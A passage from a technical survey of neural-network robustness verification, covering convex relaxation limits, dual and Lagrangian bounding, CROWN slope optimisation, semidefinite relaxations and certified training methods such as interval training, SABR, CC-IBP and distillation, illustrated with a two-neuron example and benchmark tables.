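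It is also possible to pass the barrier one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, as a function of all the neuron's inputs and not just of their sum. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + x₂. The right-hand side is never negative, so it also bounds the ReLU:

$$h_1 \le 1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 \le 1 - x_2, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad h_1 + h_2 \le 2 .$$

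The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.5, which is exact and proves the property. A neuron with many inputs has exponentially many inequalities of this kind, but a linear-time routine can find one that the current solution violates. In tests on public benchmark networks, a fast verifier built on this relaxation outperformed the best possible method subject to the barrier.

### What intervals can express

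Intervals are looser than any of these relaxations, yet they worked well on networks trained for them. Baader and colleagues proved that requiring interval proofs does not, in principle, limit what a network can compute. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates f so closely that, for every box of inputs in the region, interval propagation gives the range of f on that box to within δ at each end. So for any accurate and robust network, there is another that is almost as accurate and that interval propagation can prove robust.

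Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in what intervals can prove about them. Baader and colleagues show this with a function that falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. For one network, interval propagation gives the range 0 to 1.5, and for the other it gives the correct range of 0 to 1. The two-neuron example can be rewritten in the same way. Within the square, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, so the margin equals

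$$m = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - h_1 - h_2).$$

This network has one more neuron and gives the same margin at every point of the square. Intervals now prove the exact bound of 0.5, because a ReLU output cannot be negative. But writing the network in this form requires already knowing that h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which is the fact to be proved.

The general proof uses similar clipping neurons. It cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps placed on a grid over the input space. Baader and colleagues do not bound the size of the resulting network or say whether training could find it. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, even a grid with three values per pixel has 3⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10³⁷⁴. The theorem rules out an absolute limit on interval-certified networks, but it gives little information about networks of practical size.

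Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved limits on interval analysis in 2021. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which fixes the function and the tolerance before building a network to suit them, because here the network comes first and the specification may depend on it. They proved a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a set of points, all at least 2 apart, that no such network can classify so that interval analysis proves it robust at that radius. The number of points needed grows only in proportion to one over the radius.

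## Certificates found by optimisation (2018–2026)

CROWN and Fast-Lin use a rule to set every free parameter in their bounds. From 2018, researchers instead searched for good values separately for each image. The search can be crude because the bound holds for any values it returns.

### Any multipliers give a bound

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, start from the problem of minimising the margin and remove the equations that connect each layer to the next. They replace each equation with a penalty in the objective, equal to the amount by which the variables violate the equation times a multiplier. When the variables come from a real run of the network, every violation is zero and the objective equals the margin. Without the equations, the variables can also take other values, so the new minimum cannot exceed the true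 one. This property, called weak duality, holds for any multipliers, positive or negative.

In the two-neuron example, let z₁ and z₂ stand for the weighted sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Remove both equations and give them the same multiplier μ:

$$d(\mu) = \min\; 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + \mu\,(z_1 - x_1 - x_2) + \mu\,(z_2 - x_1 + x_2).$$

The minimum runs over all inputs in the square and, independently, over all z₁ and z₂ between −2 and 2. Since nothing connects the variables any more, each can be minimised alone. For μ ≥ 0, the inputs contribute −2μx₁, which is at least −2μ. Each z contributes μz − ReLU(z), which has two straight pieces, so its minimum lies at −2, 0 or 2. Adding everything up gives

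$$d(\mu) = -1.5 + 2\mu \;\;\text{for } 0 \le \mu \le \tfrac12, \qquad d(\mu) = 2.5 - 6\mu \;\;\text{for } \mu \ge \tfrac12 .$$

All of these values lie below the true minimum of 0.5. At μ = 0 the result is the interval bound of −1.5, and at μ = 1 it is a looser −3.5. The best choice, μ = ½, gives −0.5, the same bound as CROWN.

Gradient ascent finds good multipliers. The gradient for a multiplier is the violation of its equation at the current minimising values. At μ = 0.1, those values are z₁ = z₂ = 2 and x₁ = 1. The z's add up to 4 when they should add up to 2x₁ = 2, so μ should rise. The ascent can safely stop early. At μ = 0.3 the bound is −0.9, and if the margin had been 3.5 − h₁ − h₂, the bound would be 0.1 and the proof complete. The certificate would then be μ = 0.3, which anyone could check by evaluating d once.

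As with other duals, the convex relaxation barrier limits how tight this method's bounds can be. However, the method handles any activation function, and a user can stop it at any time and still have a valid bound. Its multipliers can be any real numbers, whereas Wong and Kolter's dual restricts them. It also handles unusual perturbation sets, such as those in which an attacker may change only a limited number of pixels.

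The time limit in the experiments was 300 seconds for each combination of an image and a rival class. On MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, the bounds nearly matched the errors an attack found for perturbations of up to 2/255. The method also gave non-trivial bounds for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, although Dvijotham and colleagues call the quality of those networks "rather poor".

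### A network that predicts the multipliers

Any multipliers give a valid bound, although poor ones make it looser, so a second neural network can predict them. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier together with a verifier network. The verifier network takes the correct label and the classifier's activations on an image, and outputs one multiplier for each equation. The training loss combines the usual classification loss with a term that grows with the bound on the worst violation. Minimising this loss trains the verifier network to give tighter bounds and the classifier to be easier to verify.

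Their classifier had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it had a test error of 1.20% and a proven worst-case error of at most 4.44%, compared with 5.82% for Wong and Kolter's training method. Training took 20 minutes in total but needed 6 minutes to match the older method, which had taken 5 hours on a slightly weaker GPU. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, the test error was 51.36% and the proven worst-case error was at most 73.33%.

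Training contributed more to these results than the predicted multipliers did. As a control, the same group trained classifiers with every multiplier set to zero, which amounts to using interval bounds. The table shows the bounds on worst-case error obtained directly from each set of multipliers. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | ε | All multipliers zero | Best predicted multipliers |
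|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.00% | 4.44% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 45.92% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 72.21% | 70.79% |

With adversarial training instead, the bound for the same kind of network was 100% on all three datasets. A full verification of the SVHN classifier lowered its bound from 41.52% to 37.56%, so prediction had left some room for improvement.

### Lagrangian decomposition

The 2018 dual has one set of multipliers for the linear layers and another for the activations. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, needed only one set, because they cut the network at fewer places. Let ẑₖ be the vector of inputs to the ReLUs of layer k, zₖ the vector of their outputs, and ẑₙ the margin. Bunel and colleagues group the constraints into blocks:

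$$\mathcal P_0:\; x \text{ in the perturbation set},\;\; \hat z_1 = W_1 x + b_1$$

$$\mathcal P_k:\; l_k \le \hat z_k \le u_k,\;\; (\hat z_k, z_k) \text{ in the triangles},\;\; \hat z_{k+1} = W_{k+1} z_k + b_{k+1}$$

Neighbouring blocks share the vector ẑₖ. The decomposition gives each block its own copy, with A marking the copy that block k − 1 produces and B the copy that block k receives. It then requires the copies to agree, and attaches a vector of multipliers ρₖ to that requirement:

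$$q(\rho) = \min\; \hat z_{A,n} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \rho_k^{\top}\bigl(\hat z_{B,k} - \hat z_{A,k}\bigr) \quad \text{with every block satisfying its own constraints.}$$

For fixed multipliers, the blocks no longer affect each other, and each has a direct solution:

1. The first block minimises −ρ₁ᵀ(W₁x + b₁). For an L∞ perturbation set, each pixel goes to its upper limit if its entry in ρ₁ᵀW₁ is positive and to its lower limit if the entry is negative.
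2. Block k minimises ρₖᵀẑ_B,k − ρₖ₊₁ᵀẑ_A,k+1, where ρₙ = −1. Substituting the linear layer splits this into a separate problem for each neuron. The minimum for an unstable neuron lies at a corner of its triangle, which is (l, 0), (0, 0) or (u, u), so the program evaluates all three and keeps the smallest value.
3. The update adds a multiple of ẑ_B,k − ẑ_A,k to ρₖ, and the procedure repeats.

These steps use the same operations as a network's forward and backward passes, so they run well on a GPU. A second version of the algorithm also penalises the squared difference between copies, which makes it possible to calculate the best step size.

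With a single hidden layer, as in the two-neuron example, both duals give the same function d(μ). Bunel and colleagues proved that in deeper networks the decomposition gives a bound at least as tight as the 2018 dual whenever both use the same multipliers for the linear layers. Both reach the same optimum if they run to convergence, so the gain is a tighter bound when time runs out before then.

They measured this inside a branch-and-bound verifier, which needs a bound for every case. The tests used three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with roughly 3,200 to 6,800 neurons and a one-hour limit per property. Each cell shows the mean time and the share of properties that timed out.

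| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, one processor | 1,589 s, 10.6% | 2,912 s, 50.7% | 3,007 s, 54.0% |
| 2018 dual, GPU | 427 s, 6.5% | 1,049 s, 20.0% | 509 s, 9.6% |
| Decomposition with squared penalty, GPU | 369 s, 5.8% | 891 s, 18.0% | 385 s, 6.8% |

Most of the improvement over Gurobi came from bounding 200 to 300 cases at once on a GPU. On the same hardware, the decomposition reduced the mean time by 14% to 24%. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) developed this combination further.

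The decomposition still treats each neuron of a layer separately. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) replaces the box of ranges in each block with a zonotope. In the two-neuron example, the box allows z₁ = z₂ = 2, but the zonotope requires |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. The sum of the two ReLUs is then at most 2, and the bound equals the exact value of 0.5 even with all multipliers at zero. Solving such a block exactly is hard when a layer has many neurons, so Jordan and colleagues relax it again. They report bounds that are tighter than those from linear programming and faster to compute.

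### Optimising the slopes of CROWN

CROWN's free numbers are the slopes a of its lower lines h ≥ az. In the two-neuron example, they matter only if a later neuron needs a lower bound on h₁ + h₂. With the same slope for both neurons,

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\ge\; a(x_1 + x_2) + a(x_1 - x_2) \;=\; 2a\,x_1 \;\ge\; -2a .$$

CROWN's rule sets the slope a to 1 here, which gives a lower bound of −2. The bound's gradient with respect to a is −2, so gradient ascent lowers a to 0, where the bound is 0. This bound is exact because both neurons output 0 at the origin.

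No fixed rule always finds the best slope. If the later neuron also receives −2x₁, a slope of 1 gives the exact minimum of h₁ + h₂ − 2x₁, which is 0, while a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of only −2. For h₁ + h₂ − x₁, the best slope is ½. The best slope depends on the quantity the verifier is bounding, and therefore on the weights of all the later layers.

Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fastened CROWN* that if each neuron has one upper and one lower line, and every calculation uses the same lines, CROWN's formula already gives the optimum of the corresponding linear program. A solver therefore cannot improve on CROWN unless the lines change. Their algorithm, FROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by projected gradient steps, resetting any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. When it computes a neuron's range, it can also choose slopes in the earlier layers specifically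 for that neuron. With more than two layers, the search can end in a local optimum, which leaves the bounds looser than necessary but still sound.

The next table compares average certified L∞ radii on MNIST networks. The linear program keeps both lower edges of each triangle. Times are per image on the same processor.

| Layers × width | CROWN | FROWN | Linear program | FROWN time | Linear program time |
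|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.3 s | 12 s |
| 20 × 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
| 5 × 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |
| 7 × 100 | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | No result | 45 s | Over 10,000 s |

FROWN certifies radii close to those from the linear program in much less time. In that comparison, its gain over CROWN was largest in the deepest network, at 31%. For CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, where the linear program was unusable, the radius grew by 4.1% with four layers, 1.0% with six and 8.8% with eight. Sigmoid networks of the same sizes gained between 18% and 38%, because FROWN can adjust both the upper and lower lines that bound each sigmoid.

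α-CROWN applies the same idea at a larger scale. It treats all the lower slopes as trainable parameters, computes the CROWN bound on a GPU, obtains its gradient by automatic differentiation, and updates every slope at once. The convex relaxation barrier still applies, but optimising the slopes behind the intermediate ranges as well makes the triangles themselves smaller. α-CROWN is now part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose β stands for multipliers attached to case splits.

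### Semidefinite relaxations

Better slopes and multipliers cannot pass the barrier. In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed a relaxation that constrains all neurons together. It starts from an exact description of h = ReLU(z) by a quadratic equation and two inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h\,(h - z) = 0 .$$

The equation forces h to equal either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The constraint that an input x lies between −1 and 1 becomes x² ≤ 1. Let the vector v contain the number 1, all inputs and all neuron outputs, so that the matrix P = vvᵀ contains the product of every pair. All the conditions above are linear in the entries of P. The only difficult requirement left is that P have the form vvᵀ. The relaxation replaces it with the weaker requirement that P be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Minimising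 the margin over such matrices is a semidefinite program, which is convex.

This is enough to prove the two-neuron example. Write s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. Adding the two equations h₁² = h₁(x₁ + x₂) and h₂² = h₂(x₁ − x₂) and rearranging gives

$$(s - x_1)^2 + (d - x_2)^2 \;=\; x_1^2 + x_2^2 \;\le\; 2 .$$

Hence s ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.414, and the margin is at least 0.086. The argument uses only the quadratic conditions and the fact that squares are never negative, both of which also hold in the relaxation. The relaxation is still not exact, but it passes the barrier of −0.5 because P has entries for products of different neurons, such as h₁h₂, which the triangle relaxation leaves out.

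This tightness requires a lot of time and memory. The interior-point methods usually used to solve these semidefinite programs need time proportional to n⁶ and memory proportional to n⁴ for n neurons (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020, *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*). Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16, which confined the method to small fully connected networks.

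Dathathri and colleagues avoided the large matrix by working with multipliers. They seek an upper bound on the violation, which is the negative of the margin. The vector y contains the number 1 and all neuron values, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Adding the quadratic constraints to the objective with multipliers λ ≥ 0 gives a function c(λ) + ½yᵀM(λ)y that is at least as large as the violation. To bound this function, they choose a number κᵢ ≥ 0 for each entry of y. If diag(κ) − M(λ) is positive semidefinite, then yᵀMy ≤ Σκᵢyᵢ² ≤ Σκᵢ. If it is not, adding the size of its most negative eigenvalue to every κᵢ makes it positive semidefinite. Every choice of λ and κ therefore gives a valid bound, as with the simpler duals, provided that the eigenvalue is computed correctly.

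Iterative methods can find that eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors. Each multiplication takes only a few passes through the network, so the program never stores the matrix and its memory use grows only in proportion to n. Dathathri and colleagues tested the method on convolutional networks trained adversarially but not for verification. Certified accuracy rose from 1% with linear programming relaxations to 88% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The networks were already robust on most of those images, but the linear relaxations were too loose to prove it.

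### Semidefinite methods in 2025 and 2026

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses semidefinite relaxations to derive tighter bounds that CROWN can propagate. It applies to perturbations bounded in L2 norm (Euclidean distance), where standard bound propagation is particularly loose. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so treating neurons one at a time includes many points the perturbation cannot reach. For a network with one neuron and a ball centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues proved that their bound can be up to √n times tighter. They verified networks with over 2 million parameters and 65,000 neurons, which were too large to verify with linear or semidefinite programs. These results do not carry over to the L∞ perturbations used in most of the other experiments.

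Semidefinite verifiers have another cost, which grows with the number of classes: they solve one program for each rival class, so 99 for a dataset with 100 classes. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combined these into one. They add a variable βⱼ for each rival class j, equal to 1 for the class with the highest score and 0 for the others, and minimise

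$$f_y(x) - \sum_{j \ne y} \beta_j\, f_j(x), \qquad \sum_{j \ne y} \beta_j = 1 .$$

The exact minimum of this expression is the smallest margin over all rivals. A semidefinite program can include the products of β and the scores, and relaxes them along with the ReLUs.

Boyer and colleagues also shrink the program by replacing each stable neuron with its linear formula. Their verifier, like some earlier ones, splits the large matrix into smaller ones that each cover two consecutive layers. Replacing a neuron with its formula can create products between layers further apart, which the smaller matrices do not contain. The verifier uses linear inequalities in place of these products, which loses some tightness.

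The following table compares the single program with two older methods that solve one program per class. "Extra cuts", which the single program also includes, are inequalities obtained by multiplying known ones together. Each cell gives the number of images certified out of those classified correctly, and the mean time per image on a 64-core machine.

| Network | ε | Single program | Per class, extra cuts | Per class, no extra cuts |
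|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers, width 100 | 0.026 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 41 of 96, 559 s |
| MNIST, 9 layers, width 200 | 0.015 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 56 of 100, 906 s |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 0.001 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 92,776 s for one image | 72,136 s for one image |

The advantage is clear only with many classes. On the narrower MNIST network, the single program was slower than both older methods and certified fewer images. On the CIFAR-100 network, which has a hundred classes, it took 35 minutes per image, while the older methods took at least 20 hours. But that network is a weak test of robustness, because it classified only 139 of the 1,000 test images correctly and a radius of 0.001 is only about a quarter of 1/255.

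*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest of the recent relaxations by adding one condition to the semidefinite program. It describes each ReLU by two quantities that are never negative, h and h − z, so the product of any two such quantities is also non-negative in a real run of the network. The *doubly non-negative* relaxation therefore requires a matrix that is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. In the two-neuron example, the semidefinite program reaches its bound of 0.086 only at a matrix whose entry for (h₁ − z₁)(h₂ − z₂) is about −0.21. The new condition rules out this matrix, so the bound improves.

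A direct solver for this program ran out of memory on a toy network with eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues instead write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of unknowns grows with n rather than n². With this method, stopping the solver early is no longer safe. The new problem is also not convex, so a solver may return a local minimum above the global minimum. Using that value as a lower bound on the margin could certify a network that is not robust.

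Each solution therefore needs a separate proof that it is globally optimal. The proof is a set of multipliers for which a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Many sets fit the same solution, and the one the solver returns may fail this test even when another would pass. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues search all of them for the set that makes the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible.

The tests used random networks with two inputs. On networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, the method matched a mixed-integer solver's exact answer in 95% of cases. On wider and deeper networks, the relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the two-column solver found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. It is not yet known whether the relaxation stays this tight on large trained networks. The search for multipliers is also a semidefinite program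 as large as the original, so the complete method does not yet scale better than a direct solver.

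## Training networks that can be certified (2018–2026)

The verifiers described so far search for a tighter bound on a fixed network. Certified training instead changes the network by including a worst-case bound in the loss, so that gradient descent finds weights for which even a bound that takes little compute is nearly exact.

Ordinary training does not favor such weights, because its loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training images. A large positive weight and a large negative one may cancel on those images without raising the loss, but interval propagation uses the weights' absolute values, so their contributions to the bound add up. The ordinary loss also does not penalize ReLU inputs close to zero, where neurons become unstable.

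The two-neuron example shows what changes when the bound enters the loss. Give both neurons an adjustable constant b:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - b), \qquad m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2 .$$

For b between 0 and 2, the true minimum margin is 0.5 + b and the interval bound is −1.5 + 2b, so raising b lifts the bound twice as fast as the minimum margin. Above b = 0.75 the bound is positive, which proves the network robust. At b = 2 the bound is exact because both neurons are off over the whole square, but this also means that the network's output no longer depends on its input there.

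Large networks show both effects. The small convolutional network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had less than a quarter as many unstable neurons after certified training as after adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their interval-trained networks were extremely sparse. They concluded that interval training strongly limits a network's capacity, which is why larger networks often do better. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports that certified networks also have sparser activations.

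### The interval loss and its schedule

The training loss of Gowal and colleagues has two parts. Let z be the scores on the unperturbed image. Let ẑ(ε) be a worst-case set of scores, with the correct class at its lower interval limit and every other class at its upper limit. With ℓ the usual cross-entropy loss and y the correct class, the network minimises

$$L = \kappa\, \ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, \ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y).$$

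The bound consists of sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so automatic differentiation gives its gradient like that of any other loss.

This training depends on two schedules. It starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. After a warm-up, κ falls linearly to a final value, usually ½, while ε rises linearly to the training radius. On MNIST, the warm-up lasted 2,000 of the 60,000 training steps and the ramp lasted 10,000. On CIFAR-10, they lasted 5,000 and 50,000 of the 100,000 steps. Gowal and colleagues explain that interval bounds can explode inside large networks if ε is too large too early. Without the ramp, none of their MNIST networks for ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is the accuracy of labeling every image "1".

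The training radius can differ from the radius at which the network is later verified. The best MNIST network at ε = 0.3 was trained at ε = 0.4, and training for CIFAR-10 used a radius 10% larger than the target.

Speed was a large part of the method's appeal. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and 2 minutes with a scaled-up version of Wong and Kolter's bound. Intervals also gave better results in most settings. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they raised the best certified accuracy of a single network trained to be certified to 32.04%, from 21.78% with the scaled-up Wong and Kolter method. At ε = 2/255 the older method was still better, with 53.89% against 50.02% for intervals.

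### Why looser bounds train better

Intervals are the loosest bounds in common use, so it was surprising that training with them produced better networks than training with CROWN or DeepZ. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and verified each with the relaxation used to train it. It measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation. "hBox" uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact formulas for stable ones. "CROWN-IBP (R)" uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bound. The last two columns are explained below.

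| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | No | No |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | No | No |

Intervals did best in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% and intervals reached 40.4%.

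Training with hBox gave worse networks than training with intervals, even though hBox is strictly tighter. The cause is the optimisation. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best weights for the looser one certify at least as many images under the tighter one, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with the tighter relaxation.

Jovanović and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Take a single input x between −1 and 1 and the output h + 1, where h = ReLU(z), z = x + w, and w is the only weight. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and intervals give exactly that. When w is below 0, CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0, which gives a bound of 1. Once w passes 0, it uses h ≥ z, and the bound drops to w, which is just above 0. The gradient on one side of the jump carries no information about the other side,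 so a descent step can cross to the looser bound and fail to get back. hBox has a similar jump wherever a neuron changes from unstable to stable.

The other explanation is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move by δ along the gradient, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. The upper line of CROWN and DeepZ contains the fraction u/(u − l), and every later layer combines and divides such fractions again. Their bounds therefore become ratios of polynomials in δ, with degree at most 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Even much lower degrees can produce many poor local optima.

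An experiment with widened intervals supports the idea that continuity matters. Widening every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. A variant that widened them by less, but introduced a few discontinuities, gave 81.8%, so the tighter intervals helped more than the discontinuities hurt. With a thousand times as many discontinuities, certified accuracy fell to 57.0%.

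The two properties do not predict how the methods rank, though. CROWN-IBP (R) has both defects and DeepZ only one, yet CROWN-IBP (R) did better in all six settings. Jovanović and colleagues also built modified relaxations to fix one defect at a time, but the fixes often made another property worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat intervals. Intervals have remained at the core of all recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

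### Mixing attacks with bounds

For any image, an attack gives a lower estimate of the true worst-case loss by evaluating the loss at one bad input, and interval arithmetic gives an upper estimate. Both are easy to compute. Training only on the attack's loss produces accurate networks that verifiers cannot certify, while training only on the interval estimate produces certifiable networks with poor accuracy. The leading methods since about 2022 train on a value between the two estimates.

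SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced under the title *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need*, propagates intervals over only a small part of the perturbation set. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives the steps:

1. Run an attack to find a bad input inside the perturbation set.
2. Choose a fraction α, and move the attack point, if necessary, far enough inwards that a box of radius αε around it fits inside the set.
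3. Propagate intervals over that small box and use the resulting bound in the loss.

In the original two-neuron example, the attack finds the corner (1, 1), where the margin is 0.5. With α = 0.1, the box covers x₁ and x₂ from 0.8 to 1. The first weighted sum runs from 1.6 to 2, so the first neuron is stable. The second sum runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The interval bound is 2.5 − 2 − 0.2 = 0.3, compared with −1.5 over the full square. For general α, the bound is 0.5 − 2α.

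This number does not cover inputs outside the small box, so it is not a certificate. The guarantee comes instead from a sound verifier that checks the finished network over the whole perturbation set, usually by branch-and-bound.

In 2024 De Palma and five co-authors described what SABR has in common with simpler mixtures. They call a loss *expressive* if a parameter α moves it continuously, and without ever decreasing, from the attack loss at α = 0 to the interval loss at α = 1. Two of their losses need no small box:

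- CC-IBP mixes the margins. It computes (1 − α) times the margin at the attack point plus α times the interval bound, and then takes the loss.
- MTL-IBP takes the two losses first and mixes those with the same weights.

In the example at α = 0.1, CC-IBP uses the margin 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3, which happens to equal SABR's. With two classes, the cross-entropy of a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), so the CC-IBP loss is 0.55. The MTL-IBP loss is 0.60, and it is never lower than the CC-IBP loss because cross-entropy is convex.

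IBP-R (2022) adds a penalty to adversarial training. For each unstable neuron, the penalty grows with u·|l|, which is twice the area of the triangle relaxation, and vanishes when the neuron becomes stable.

The best value of α depends strongly on the radius. For CC-IBP, De Palma used 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255, where the attack supplies 99% of the margin in the loss. Even so, the networks trained at 2/255 reached a certified accuracy of 63.5%, while one trained on attacks alone reached 1.2% on the first 500 test images. The two kinds of training also differed in other ways, including length, but a small weight on the bounds is evidently enough when a strong verifier is used to certify the network.

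### Distillation from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, and in February 2026 De Palma used them as teachers. The method, CC-Dist, first adversarially trains a teacher with the same architecture as the student. It then trains the student with CC-IBP plus a loss term that pulls the student's features (the activations just before the last linear layer) towards the teacher's.

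The added term also covers a worst case. Let tᵢ be the teacher's i-th feature on the unperturbed image. For the student, the method computes each feature at the attack point and also its interval limits over the perturbation set. It mixes the attack value with each limit in the proportions 1 − α and α, which gives a lower value $\underline h_i$ and an upper value $\bar h_i$. The penalty is

$$\frac{5}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w} \max\bigl\{(\underline h_i - t_i)^2,\; (\bar h_i - t_i)^2\bigr\},$$

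where w is the number of features. It uses the same α as CC-IBP, so both parts of the loss shift together between attack and bound.

Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, distillation raised mean standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and mean certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy did not change measurably. On ImageNet images downscaled to 64 × 64 pixels, at ε = 1/255, certified accuracy rose from 13.56% to 14.12%, more than twice what Gowal and colleagues had reached on the same task with interval training.

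The teacher has to be robust. With a teacher trained in the standard way, the student's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 62.52%, lower than without any teacher. A more accurate teacher also does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, a teacher with a different and stronger architecture produced a worse student, although De Palma had trained that teacher for fewer epochs.

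### The price in accuracy and time

The next table compares the certified methods with adversarial training and with no defence. The figures come from De Palma, except those for undefended networks, which come from Gowal and colleagues and use 2018 architectures. "Under attack" is the accuracy that remains after a strong attack. The "intervals only" rows give the best results for that method in De Palma's comparison with earlier work. Times are for one Nvidia RTX 8000 GPU, and those for CC-Dist include the teacher.

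| Task | Training | Standard accuracy | Under attack | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Undefended | 83.34% | 12.76% | – | – |
| | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2%* | 0.6 h |
| | Intervals only | 68.06% | – | 56.18% | – |
| | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% | 4.4 h |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 5.1 h |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Undefended | 83.34% | 0% | 0% | – |
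| | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0%* | 0.6 h |
| | Intervals only | 48.94% | – | 34.97% | – |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% | 4.4 h |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 5.2 h |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4%* | 9.6 h |
| | Intervals only | 26.77% | – | 19.82% | – |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% | 14.6 h |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 24.7 h |

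\* First 500 test images only. The distilled networks scored 64.4%, 35.8% and 32.6% on the same images.

At small perturbation radii, training a network to be certifiable now reduces its standard accuracy moderately. CC-Dist's standard accuracy is 6.6 points lower than that of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 3.3 points lower on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 the gap is 23 points, and CC-Dist's network misclassifies almost half of the unperturbed images.

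At a radius of 8/255, newer methods have improved on the 2021 interval-only result by six points in standard accuracy but by almost nothing in certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. SortNet, an architecture built to have a small Lipschitz constant, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy.

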